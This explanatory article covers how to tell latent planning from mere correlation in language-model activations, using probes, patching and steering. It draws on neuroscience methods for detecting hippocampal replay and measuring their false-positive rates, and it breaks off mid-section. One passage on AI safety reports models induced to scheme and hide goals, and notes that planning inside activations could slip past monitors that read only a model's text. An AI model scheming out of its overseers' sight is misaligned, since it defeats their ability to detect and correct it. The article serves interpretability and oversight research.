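# How to tell planning from predictive correlation in language model activations

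## Why a model's activations can predict later words without planning them

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. While it produces one token, its internal state often carries information about tokens it will write several places later. Predicting a later token from the internal state at an earlier one is called future-token decoding. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested this in GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion adjustable numbers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the researchers tested whether the model's internal state at "in" was enough to recover "York" as well as "New". Their best method recovered later tokens with about 48% accuracy, while guessing from common pairs of tokens got 20% of the tokens after the next one right.

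The model may have already selected "York" and chosen earlier words to lead to it. But a model that did not plan beyond its next token could give the same result, because "New York" is a very common phrase and a sentence that locates Madison Square Garden has few other endings.

### How a transformer writes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, the vector $x^l$ at layer $l$ becomes

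$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feedforward}(x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)).$$

A token's position is its place in the text, and an activation is the vector at a given layer and position. A model with 40 layers produces about 4,000 activations when it processes 100 tokens.

The feedforward step works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model compares the current vector with those at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds in a weighted mixture of their information. A mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero, so an activation depends only on the text up to its own position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

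Later positions can read whatever the model computed at an early position, so a transformer can prepare a word in advance. But later positions can also read the earlier words, and can often compute the answer from them instead of relying on a prepared one.

A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one property or word, such as "Texas" or "the line is about to end". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train auxiliary networks to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

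A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as the word the model will write five tokens later. Its accuracy measures how much information the activations contain about that property, whether or not the model uses it.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts and copy an activation from the first run into the corresponding place in the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first's, the model was using information in that activation.

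Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### The text as a common cause

A model computes its activation $A$ at one layer and position from the text so far, $C$. That text also influences $W$, a word that appears several tokens later. This shared cause is enough to make $A$ and $W$ correlate, because $A$ carries information about $C$ and therefore about $W$. A barometer predicts storms in the same way. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings rain, but holding the needle still would not stop the rain.

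There may also be an arrow from $A$ to $W$, which is the one in dispute. A probe estimates $P(W \mid A = a)$, the probability of the later word when the activation happens to be $a$. The disputed arrow concerns $P(W \mid do(A = a))$, the probability of that word when someone sets the activation to $a$ without changing the text. The first probability can be high even if the second does not depend on $a$.

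The text can influence $W$ without going through $A$, because later positions can use attention to get information directly from the relevant earlier word. Everything a transformer writes is computed from activations, but not necessarily from the one a researcher has chosen to probe.

Some correlation between activations and later words is close to guaranteed. If the program always picks the most probable token, the text so far determines both $A$ and every later token. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover later words from any activation that preserved the text well enough, by doing the rest of the model's computation itself. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, warn that probes overestimate what a model represents when the classifier learns the task on its own. The results from GPT-J also fit the text being a common cause of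 the activation and the later words. When the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, Pal and colleagues recovered the token after it 26% of the time, compared with 95% when the model's probability was above 90%. Decoding works best where the text leaves little doubt about what follows, although a model with a firm plan might show the same pattern.

A probe can predict a later word from a model's activations even when the model hasn't planned that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of an imaginary model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After it writes 4, its activations must encode the 4 for it to write 6 next. A probe trained to predict the number three places ahead can learn to output 10 whenever the activations encode a 4, and it will always be right. Yet the model only needs a rule for adding two, and it doesn't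 have to represent 10 until it has written 8. They also mention a model that only ever writes one token, for which a probe can be perfectly accurate without using the activations.

An intervention alone would not show that the even-number model isn't planning. Suppose we replace the activations at 4 with those from a moment when the model had just written 10. A model that adds two will now write 12, then 14, then 16. The change affects all the numbers that follow, but it does so through the visible numbers, each of which determines the next. So $A$ can have a real effect on $W$ through the words in between, even though $A$ contains no representation of $W$.

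In real models too, a probe can predict a later word from activations that have little effect on that word. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who in 2025 had treated successful probing as evidence of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted which of four common animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, it scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals and patched the last token's activations from one prompt into the other, at all layers at once. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the animal from the other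 prompt. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed.

The patch covered only one position, so it would not have removed a plan stored elsewhere in the prompt. But that was the position where the probe had succeeded. A likely explanation is that the opening sentence makes some animals more probable than others, and the model could still attend to that sentence after the patch.

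The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses also appears with properties other than future words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. When the researchers removed features that the probe weighted heavily but that did not especially affect the model's answer, 6% of the answers flipped. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13% and 27%. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already argued that a network can encode a property incidentally, without needing it for its task.

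### Three readings of a successful decoding

On the first reading, the text influences both the probed activation and the later word, but the model doesn't use that activation to produce the word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, describe how this could happen in rhyming verse. The position at a line break may attend heavily to the word that the next line has to rhyme with. Its activation then contains information about the rhyme, even if no later computation reads it from that position. This seems to happen in practice, since patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in all but one of the models they tested.

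On the second reading, the later word does depend on the activation, but only because a feature that helps predict the next word also helps predict later ones. In a passage about bookkeeping, for example, a feature for finance helps the model predict the next word, and it remains useful for later words because the passage stays on the same subject. Wu and colleagues call such features breadcrumbs. They contrast breadcrumbs with pre-caching, in which a model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token because it will be useful later, and they devised a training method to distinguish the two.

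The third interpretation is planning. The activation represents the later word itself, and this representation causes the model to write that word and to choose the words leading up to it.

If patching an activation leaves the later words unchanged, that can rule out the second and third readings, at least for the patched position. Patching is much less useful for choosing between those two readings. Swapping the finance feature for a cookery feature would probably change the whole passage, including the words in between, even though the model was not working towards any particular word. A definition of planning therefore has to require more than that the activation affects later words.

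### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen start from the ordinary sense of the word: to plan is to work out which actions, in which order, will achieve a goal. Most earlier studies, they argue, had looked inside models for a goal and not for any reasoning directed at it. Their definition, which takes its two terms from Lindsey and colleagues, asks for both. A model that has received $n$ tokens engages in latent planning (planning in its activations, not written out in the text) if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

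1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning words after which $t$ fits.

The first condition alone is stricter than requiring that a later word can be decoded from the activations. It excludes the even-number model, which has no representation of 10, and activations that predict a word but don't help produce it.

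Showing that a representation causes a later word is still not enough to show planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might well represent Austin at the word "Texas", two tokens before it writes "Austin". Suppose that researchers delete that representation and the model no longer writes "Austin". The first condition then holds. But the only word in between is "is", which the model can predict without any information about the capital, so the early representation did not affect the word leading up to "Austin". The model did something closer to looking up an answer early and keeping it until it was needed.

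The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a contrasting case, because it depends on the sound of a word the model has not yet written. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examined the activations of three small open models just before they wrote an article. In the later layers, a linear map from these activations included the correct word after the article in its top five predictions about 90% of the time. The researchers then altered the activations along a single direction that represented whether the predicted word begins with a vowel sound. At the best layers, this switched the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases. Here, information about a later word does determine the word before it. However, the predicted word comes directly after the article, and Kim and Lee changed only the information about its sound,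 not the word itself. They also note that their evidence relies on an auxiliary probe and does not identify the exact computation.

This definition does not match the distinction between breadcrumbs and pre-caching. An early representation of "Austin" doesn't help predict "is", so if training produced it to help predict the later word, it is pre-caching, yet it fails the second condition. In the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which Hanna and Ameisen used, a representation of "accountant" at the last word is useful immediately because it favours "an" over "a". By Wu and colleagues' standard it could pass for a breadcrumb, a by-product of predicting the next word, yet it meets the second condition for planning. The mismatch arises because Wu and colleagues ask why a model came to have a feature, while Hanna and Ameisen ask what the feature does to the text.

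The second condition also has a weakness. A person who knew that the sentence would end in "Austin" would also say "is". Where grammar dictates the words along the way, backward planning cannot change them, so failing to find it is weak evidence that the model isn't planning. A fair test needs sentences in which different endings call for different beginnings. Even then, it is hard to tell whether a context licenses one particular word, because most contexts license many. In one of the animal stories, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but many other animals can be small and curious. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that this condition is the harder of the two to measure.

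### Why the difference matters

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Many safety checks rely on what a model writes, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have induced models to scheme, or pursue secret goals, and have caught them by reading this reasoning. A model that could plan well in its activations might scheme without alerting anyone who reads only its text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety methods that work on behaviour alone are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want while holding other aims.

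If researchers mistake a by-product for a plan, they may build and trust a monitor based on a feature unrelated to the model's aims. They may also miss real planning if they dismiss every early signal as correlation. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, which had up to 14 billion parameters, but the planning they did find increased with model size. They also observe that a hidden goal may drive a model's behaviour without producing any single token that reveals it, and a probe for future words could miss such a goal.

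*What's the plan?* (2026) cites the finding that models nudged by a prompt towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that rationalises it. The paper counts this as evidence of implicit planning, on the grounds that the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasoning. That may be right, but the nudge in the prompt can also influence the reasoning and the answer separately. This common cause is easy to overlook, and because of it the case needs the same tests as any other.

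Asking a model how it chose a word is not a reliable way to tell whether it planned. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Kim and Lee found a similar gap in their models, where the direction that controlled the choice of article had only weak and inconsistent effects on the models' answers when asked whether a word began with a vowel sound.

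A rat cannot report whether it is remembering a route, so neuroscientists who study hippocampal replay, in which cells fire at rest in the same order as during an earlier run, have to infer it from the recordings. They must also estimate how often chance or a more mundane cause would produce an equally convincing sequence. One standard method is to scramble a single aspect of the data, repeat the analysis, and count how often the effect still appears. The same check works on a probe for future words. Researchers who study transformers also have an advantage, because they can record every activation exactly and rerun the same text with just one of them changed.

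## How neuroscientists detect replay and how often they are wrong

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires mainly when an animal is in one spot, called the cell's place field. A rat running along a track passes through one field after another, so its place cells fire in an order that traces the route. When the rat later stops to eat or falls asleep, some of the same cells may fire again in that order or in reverse, which is called replay. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) write in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* that a replay typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds, which makes it about 20 times faster than the run. Replays tend to coincide with sharp-wave ripples, which are short bouts of fast oscillation in the electrical activity of the hippocampus.

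However, place cells also fire often at rest, and some of that firing will by chance match the order in which the cells fired on the track. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz et al., 2024) presents a method for estimating how often researchers mistake these chance sequences for replay, even though no external sign shows when a rat is recalling a track.

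### From a burst of spikes to a score

Researchers first pick out candidate events, which are moments when the rat is almost still and the combined firing of the recorded cells rises far above its average, usually by more than three standard deviations. Takigawa and colleagues kept bursts lasting 100 to 750 milliseconds in which at least five place cells fired. In most analyses they also required a strong ripple.

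They then cut each event into bins of 20 milliseconds and estimated which position on the track the spikes in each bin stood for. Suppose that cell $i$ fires at an average rate $f_i(x)$ when the rat is at position $x$, and that it fires $n_i$ spikes in a bin lasting $\tau$ seconds. A Bayesian decoder gives each position the probability

$$P(x \mid n) = C\,P(x)\left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\right)\exp\left(-\tau\sum_i f_i(x)\right).$$

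Here $P(x)$ is the probability of each position before anyone looks at the spikes, and $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product is large at positions where the cells that fired usually fire. The exponential lowers the probability of positions where the cells as a group usually fire more. The formula treats spikes as independent of one another once the position is fixed, which isn't true of real neurons.

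The result is a table of probabilities with a column for each time bin and a row for each stretch of track. In a clean replay, the high probabilities form a diagonal band. Researchers use several methods to score how closely an event matches this pattern.

Rank-order correlation does without the decoder. It ranks the cells by the position of their fields, ranks the spikes by time, and compares the two:

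$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a spike's two ranks and $n$ is the number of spikes. A perfect forward replay scores 1 and a perfect reverse replay scores −1.

Weighted correlation measures how strongly position changes with time across the whole table, with each entry counting in proportion to its probability $p_{ij}$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{ij} p_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(t_j-\bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} p_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\;\sum_{ij} p_{ij}(t_j-\bar{t})^2}}.$$

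The means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{t}$ use the same weights. A third method tries straight lines at many slopes and heights, adds up the probability within 10 centimetres of each line, and keeps the highest total.

A line fit will miss a replay that speeds up or slows down, while rank-order correlation tolerates gaps and jumps. The scores also mix up speed and coherence. Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* that fast events tend to reach significance even when they are less coherent.

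To learn what scores to expect by chance, researchers shuffle one aspect of the event and score it again, perhaps 1,000 times. The shuffled copies serve as a null model of what the data would look like without replay. At the usual threshold of 0.05, an event counts as a replay if it scores higher than 95% of its shuffled copies.

### What a shuffle keeps and what it destroys

The common shuffles differ in which aspect of the data they rearrange.

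| Shuffle | What changes | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-bin permutation | The order of the decoded time bins | Which cells fire together within a bin | Continuity between bins, including bursts that span several |
| Circular shift of spike trains | Each cell's spikes slide in time by a separate random amount, and those that run off the end re-enter at the start | Each cell's own firing pattern, and its place field | The timing of cells relative to one another |
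| Circular shift of place fields | Each cell's field slides along the track by a separate random distance | Every spike and its timing | The position of the fields relative to one another |
| Circular shift of decoded positions | Each time bin's probabilities slide along the track separately | How sharply each bin points to one place | The relation between positions in successive bins |
| Cell-identity shuffle | The pairing of spike trains with place fields | All the spike trains and all the fields | The match between a cell's firing and its own field |

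*Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, a study of the taste cortex in mice, used two of these methods on the same recordings. Sliding each neuron's spikes in time preserved its autocorrelation, the resemblance between its firing at one moment and the next, but changed which neurons fired together. Shuffling the order of 5-millisecond bins preserved which neurons fired together but changed each neuron's autocorrelation.

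This matters for replay because place cells often fire in bursts. A second spike a few milliseconds after the first adds very little information about position, yet many tests count it as new evidence.

If four cells whose fields lie along the track in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 fire in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the rank-order correlation is 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders score at least that high, so chance alone would do this well 17% of the time. If each cell fires a quick burst of three spikes instead of one, the order of the cells is no better than before. But shuffling the 12 spikes individually breaks up the bursts, so fewer than 1% of the shuffles match the original score, and the event looks significant.

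Takigawa and colleagues measured this effect on randomized data. At a threshold of 0.05, rank-order correlation detected replay about 17% of the time when they included every spike, and close to 5% of the time when they used only the median spike from each cell.

Bursts cause similar trouble after decoding. If one cell fires across three successive time bins, the decoder will tend to put the rat in the same spot in all three, which looks like part of a smooth path. Permuting the bins breaks up that part, so the shuffled copies are more jagged than the original and less likely to correlate with time by chance. Takigawa and colleagues compared four shuffles and found that time-bin permutation detected the most replays at the usual threshold but also had the highest false-positive rate. When they set all four to the same false-positive rate, it detected the fewest.

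The effect of a cell-identity shuffle depends on whether it reassigns whole spike trains or single spikes. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that spreading one cell's spikes across several cells assumes an independence that real neurons lack, so too many events are classified as replay. Reassigning each spike train as a unit avoids this problem.

### Measuring the error rate

Takigawa and colleagues used recordings from five rats over ten sessions. In each session, a rat ran back and forth on two unfamiliar tracks, each two metres long, and rested in a pot beforehand and afterwards. Pauses on the tracks yielded 4,643 candidate events, and the rest afterwards yielded more than 14,000. (The rest beforehand bears on the dispute over preplay, activity that seems to match a track before the rat has entered it.)

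The false-positive rate is the share of cases without an effect in which a test reports one. To estimate it, the researchers made three copies of every candidate event and randomly reassigned the place fields among the cells in each copy, so that the copies resembled real events but could not be replays of either track. They then ran the same detection procedure on the copies and took the share that passed as their estimate.

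An event counted as replay if its weighted correlation was higher than that of 95% of its shuffled copies under each of two shuffles, one that circularly shifted the place fields and one that permuted the time bins. If both shuffles had captured chance correctly, no more than 5% of randomized events should have passed for a given track. But 7.5% passed among those made from pauses on the tracks, and 8.7% among those made from rest afterwards. Bringing the rate back to about 5% required tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.032 for the pauses and 0.028 for the rest.

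The false-positive rate is the share of non-replays that pass the test, and an excess of three or four percentage points can raise the share of detections that are wrong by much more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are real replays and the test finds them all. If 8.7% of the other 900 also pass, that adds 78 false replays, and 44% of the detections are wrong. Even if the false-positive rate were actually 5%, 31% of the detections would be wrong.

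Other detection methods had estimated false-positive rates from 2% to 18% at the same nominal threshold. Takigawa and colleagues therefore reject the common argument that replay must exist because more than 5% of events are significant. A method can also seem more sensitive than it is because its false-positive rate is higher. With one shuffle, about 50% of the candidate events from pauses counted as replays, compared with 40% with two. When the researchers adjusted both methods to a 5% false-positive rate, the figures were 32% with one shuffle and 35% with two.

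The estimated error rate depends on how one randomizes the data. The researchers also made false events by sliding the place fields, sliding the spike trains, and borrowing place fields from a different recording session. The estimate came out much too low whenever the randomization and the test's own shuffle rearranged the same dimension, place or time. For example, if someone makes false events by sliding place fields at random, then tests each one against copies whose fields have slid at random again, about 5% will pass because the events and the copies come from the same distribution. This happens however badly the shuffle represents real brain activity. Reassigning fields between cells, or borrowing them from another session, gave the highest estimates in most cases.

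In the first round of eLife's published reviews of *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, all the reviewers objected to using the cell-identity shuffle to measure false positives. One later explained how it could miss some of them. More excitable cells may have several place fields and also fire more during candidate events, and the shuffle erases that link. Real events that aren't replays could then pass more often than randomized ones, so the estimate is only a lower bound. The same reviewer worried that swapping fields between cells is too similar to sliding them, which would favour methods that use the sliding shuffle. The researchers responded with the comparison of four randomizations and concluded that any such bias was fairly small.

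Another reviewer argued that a stricter threshold does not remove the cause of an error. If events pass a shuffle test because of artefacts at the ends of the track, a stricter threshold will keep the events with the strongest artefacts. Takigawa and colleagues accept this in the published version and recommend the adjustment only for comparing methods. The figures of 7.5% and 8.7% are best read as minimums.

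### A check that ignores order

With two tracks, the researchers could check their detections without using the order of firing. When the sequence test detects a replay of track 1, the cells involved should also fire at rates that fit track 1 better than track 2.

For this check, the researchers used only cells with fields on both tracks. They decoded each event over the positions of both tracks together, added up all the probability that fell on each track, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

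$$L = \log\frac{\sum P(\text{track 1})}{\sum P(\text{track 2})}.$$

Rearranging the time bins leaves $L$ unchanged. To put $L$ on a common scale, the researchers compared it with values from a shuffle that randomly swapped each cell's two fields between the tracks. They then took the average $L$ of the events that the sequence test had assigned to track 1 and subtracted the average for track 2. If the sequence matches arose by chance, the difference should be about zero.

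As the researchers made the threshold stricter, the average sequence score of the events that passed necessarily rose in both the real and the randomized data, because they were selecting for that score. The difference in $L$ rose only in the real data. With error rates matched at 5%, most methods gave a difference of about 2 for pauses on the tracks and about 1 for the rest period afterwards.

Counting significant events would have given the wrong answer for rest events with weak ripples. About 20% of these events passed at the usual threshold, twice the 10% expected by chance with two tracks and a 5% error rate on each. But the difference in $L$ stayed near zero at every threshold. When the researchers corrected for the measured error rate, the share that passed fell to about 10%.

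This is good evidence about groups of events, but it cannot confirm any single event. As one reviewer pointed out, it also uses the same kind of decoder as the sequence test and likewise assumes that spikes are independent.

### Recordings in which coordination is impossible

Grid cells, in a neighbouring region called the medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many regularly spaced places instead of one. Much of the communication between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex passes through this region. If replay helps to store memories in the cortex, one might expect place cells and grid cells to replay the same route at the same time. In 2016, Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry reported that grid cells in the deep layers do replay together with place cells. A year later, O'Neill and colleagues reported that the superficial layers replay independently of the hippocampus.

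In *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) applied methods modelled on both studies to data where any coordination had to be spurious, because the place cells came from five rats and the grid cells from five others, recorded at different times. They paired each place-cell replay with a random stretch of grid-cell firing of the same length.

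In the first method, the researchers fitted a line to the route in the place-cell event and measured how much of the position probability decoded from the grid cells fell near it. They compared the result with three null models: pairing the grid cells with other place-cell events, shifting the grid cells' maps along the track, and shifting the cells' spikes in time. In the second method, they used the place-cell line to assign a position to each grid-cell spike, then tested whether the resulting map resembled the cell's real one. They ran each analysis 1,000 times with new random pairings.

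The table gives the percentage of runs in which they found significant coordination.

| Requirements | Line method, other events | Line method, shifted maps | Line method, shifted spikes | Map method, shifted spikes | Map method, shifted maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 56.9 | 60.5 | 0.0 | 73.6 | 33.5 |
| Stricter selection of place-cell replays | 8.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 70.9 | 13.9 |
| The same, with at least five grid-cell spikes | 34.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

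Under the lenient requirements, shifting spikes in time produced no false results with the first method and false results in almost three quarters of runs with the second. A shuffle's error rate depends on the score it is used with and on how researchers selected the data, so it makes little sense to call a shuffle safe in general.

Many of the false matches probably arose because all the rats had run on similar tracks and their place cells tended to cluster near the ends. As a result, 21% of the pairs of place cells and grid cells from different animals had significantly correlated maps. The environment had shaped both sets of cells, much as a text shapes both a language model's activations and its later words. Grid cells also made a match more likely because a cell that fires in many places fits many routes. The lenient analysis added to the problem by accepting stretches with a single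 spike.

Stricter criteria sometimes lowered some error rates but raised others. When Trimper and colleagues lowered only the threshold for place-cell replays, from 0.2 to 0.025, three of the error rates fell but the highest rose from 73.6% to 85.7%. Most of the improvement in the line method came from requiring place-cell replays to pass a shuffle test on spike times as well as one on place fields. Requiring five grid-cell spikes then almost eliminated the worst error in the map method, but made another error four times as common.

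The 2016 finding could still be correct despite these percentages, because that study used a track three times as long and recorded from different layers. The 1,000 runs also all drew on the same ten rats, so any quirk in those recordings affected every run. But a result from these methods cannot count as evidence of coordination until someone has shown that it disappears when coordination is impossible.

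### Four controls to carry forward

The first control is a null model that preserves the data's structure. The same difficulty arises in research on attention, where some studies concluded that attention fluctuates rhythmically after finding stronger rhythms in their data than in copies shuffled in time. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* points out that this shuffling removes all structure in time, so data that drift without any rhythm can also pass the test. A stronger effect in the data than in the shuffled copies shows only that the data contain something the shuffle removed, so a good shuffle should remove the claimed effect and as little else as possible.

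Measuring the false-positive rate of a replay detection method means running the whole procedure, including the selection of events, on data randomized in a way the test does not use. For example, *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* selects events in which the decoded position moves smoothly, then requires each to pass a cell-identity shuffle. This may be a sensible test, but shuffling cell identities again would be a poor way to measure its false-positive rate. Sliding the spike trains in time would be more informative.

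Researchers also need a check that is independent of the score they used to select events and relevant to the claim in dispute. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (Forli, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,887 events in which place cells fired in an order that matched a flight. These events coincided with sharp-wave ripples, which the researchers detected from a separate electrical signal. This supports the view that the events are the same kind of activity as replay in rats. It is weaker evidence about the order of firing, because ripples accompany surges of activity in general. Checking which track the cells represent is a more direct test of the content of the supposed memory.

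Finally, researchers should run the test on data in which the effect cannot exist. Adding artificial effects to such data can also show whether the test misses real ones. In *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains and found no replay in the rest period after a learning task. They then inserted artificial replays, made from the brain's responses to individual items, into a rest recording from before the participants had seen any of the material. Their method detected these replays only when there was more than one sequence per second, so its failure to find replay after learning was weak evidence that none had occurred. Fully simulated data had made the method look more sensitive than it was. With a language model, researchers can easily produce data in which the effect cannot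 exist by pairing the activations from one text with the later words of another.

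## Neuroscience disputes over what a decoded signal means

A well-calibrated test can detect a firing sequence without establishing what produced it. Place cells may fire in the order of a route because the animal is recalling the route or preparing to take it, or because the connections among the cells favour that order for reasons unrelated to the route.

### Preplay before a first visit

Replay researchers usually search the rest period after a run for the order in which cells fired during it. In *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, Dragoi and Tonegawa (2011) searched the rest period before the run instead. They recorded place cells in mice resting on a familiar track while a barrier closed off a new arm. After the mice had run along the new arm, the researchers took the order of the place fields there and searched the earlier rest for bursts of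 firing in the same or the reverse order. Of the bursts involving at least four of the new arm's cells, 14.2% matched, compared with 3.2% expected by chance.

Two findings count against the possibility that the mice treated the new arm as a continuation of the familiar track, which would make the bursts ordinary replay. Of the 75 matching bursts, 54 had no significant correlation with the order of the fields on the familiar track. Some cells had also been silent on that track, so their order on the new arm could not have come from it. Among 24 triplets of these cells, 16 fired in an order that perfectly matched their later fields. Chance would give eight, because three cells can fire in six orders and two of them, forward and reverse, count as a match.

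In a second experiment, four mice rested in a high-walled box before their first run on any straight track. They could not see the track from the box. The firing order in 16.1% of their bursts matched the order in which the same cells later fired on the track, and all four mice showed the effect.

Dragoi and Tonegawa concluded that the hippocampus already has a stock of firing sequences, and that a new experience uses some of them. Researchers working with rats later estimated that the stock covers 15 or more future experiences in a given setting. Dragoi still held this view in 2024, when Medical Xpress described his work on a "preconfigured network" of neurons, whose sequences he thinks the brain uses to represent the outside world.

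Other researchers then recorded hundreds of place cells at once while rats explored several new environments. There were many synchronous bursts before the rats had entered an environment, but the order of firing did not correlate with the order during later runs. To check whether the size of their recordings explained the difference, the researchers repeated the analysis on 8,310 bursts using only 15 randomly chosen cells. The median strength of the correlation was 0.35 in the real data and 0.36 in shuffled data. They also gave rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning depend on. Rats that explored under the drug did not develop the sequences that normally follow experience.

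Dragoi and Tonegawa attributed earlier failures to find preplay to insensitive methods and small samples. That explanation doesn't fit a negative result from hundreds of cells. But the drug experiment doesn't rule out preplay, since the drug acted on what the rats learned during the run.

Dragoi and Tonegawa's 2011 paper also calculates that the probability of getting 14.2% by chance is less than $10^{-32}$, but the test it uses has a weakness. It treats every burst as an independent draw, while a resting hippocampus may repeat a few sequences often. If one of them happens to resemble the order of the fields on the new arm, every repetition counts as another success. The first experiment had three mice and two running directions, so there were only six orders to match, and a couple of chance resemblances could have produced many of the 75 events. The second experiment is stronger in this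 respect because the effect appeared in each mouse.

### One set of recordings, two answers

Wu and Wei returned to the question in September 2026 with recordings from four rats that slept, ran on a straight track and slept again. Instead of fitting a line to each event, they modelled the decoded position $z$ as moving with a steady speed $\lambda$ and some random jitter:

$$dz = \lambda\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

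Here $dW$ is a small random step and $\sigma$ sets the size of the jitter. The model also allowed the position to stand still or jump at random for part of an event, and it estimated which of these was happening in each 10-millisecond bin. The researchers could then test whether the position moved coherently along the track for longer than in shuffled data.

| | Sleep before the run | Awake pauses | Sleep after the run |
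|---|---|---|---|
| Events with at least 20 ms of coherent movement | 9.82% | 49.72% | 18.05% |
| More movement than with shuffled time bins? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More movement than with shuffled neuron identities? | Not significantly | Yes | Yes |
| More movement than with shifted place fields? | Not significantly | Yes | Yes |
| Excess of movements over 100 ms, relative to shuffled time bins | 0.64% | 16.07% | 4.21% |

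A researcher would report preplay if they used only the time-bin shuffle, but not if they used either of the others. The time-bin shuffle tests only whether the decoded position moves smoothly, while the other two test whether each cell's own place field matters. Before the run, the cells' real fields gave no clear advantage over fields taken at random from other cells, which is hard to reconcile with a preview of that particular track.

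The effect was also small. Among the 6,749 events before the run, sequences as long as a classic replay exceeded the number expected by chance by only about 43, or 0.64% of the events. Wu and Wei caution that even this may be an overestimate, because the time-bin shuffle also breaks up the smooth firing of individual neurons.

Wu and Wei suggest that the choice of shuffle may explain why earlier studies disagreed. This could account for later reports of preplay that relied on shuffled time bins. The explanation is less convincing for the 2011 result, because Dragoi and Tonegawa shuffled the order of the place cells, which is much closer to the 2026 test that showed no evidence of preplay. The two studies also differed in species and in how they scored sequences, so the original finding remains unexplained.

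Any preplay that does exist might be replay of a similar earlier experience. For example, a rat that has walked along the walls of its cage has some experience of straight paths, a possibility Wu and Wei mention. In *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics*, researchers raised animals inside spheres, which deprived them of straight lines, and recorded them at 24 days old. The animals still showed preplay of a straight track during the sleep before their first run on it. Preplay therefore does not seem to require experience with straight paths, although the result does not resolve the disagreement over shuffles.

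### A simulated network that preplays any track

Preplay could also be a by-product of how neurons connect. Breffle, Germaine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* by simulating a hippocampus with 375 excitatory neurons in 15 overlapping clusters. Two excitatory neurons could connect only if they shared a cluster. The researchers assigned neurons to clusters at random, stored no map of any track in the connections, and gave the network no means of learning.

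To simulate a run, the researchers fed the neurons two signals, each strongest at one end of the track and weaker towards the other. Each neuron received the signals with random strengths, plus a bias of up to 4% that depended on its clusters. These inputs and the connections between neurons were enough to produce place fields, and neurons in the same cluster tended to have similar ones. To simulate sleep, they removed both signals. The network then produced spontaneous bursts, which they decoded using the place fields from the runs.

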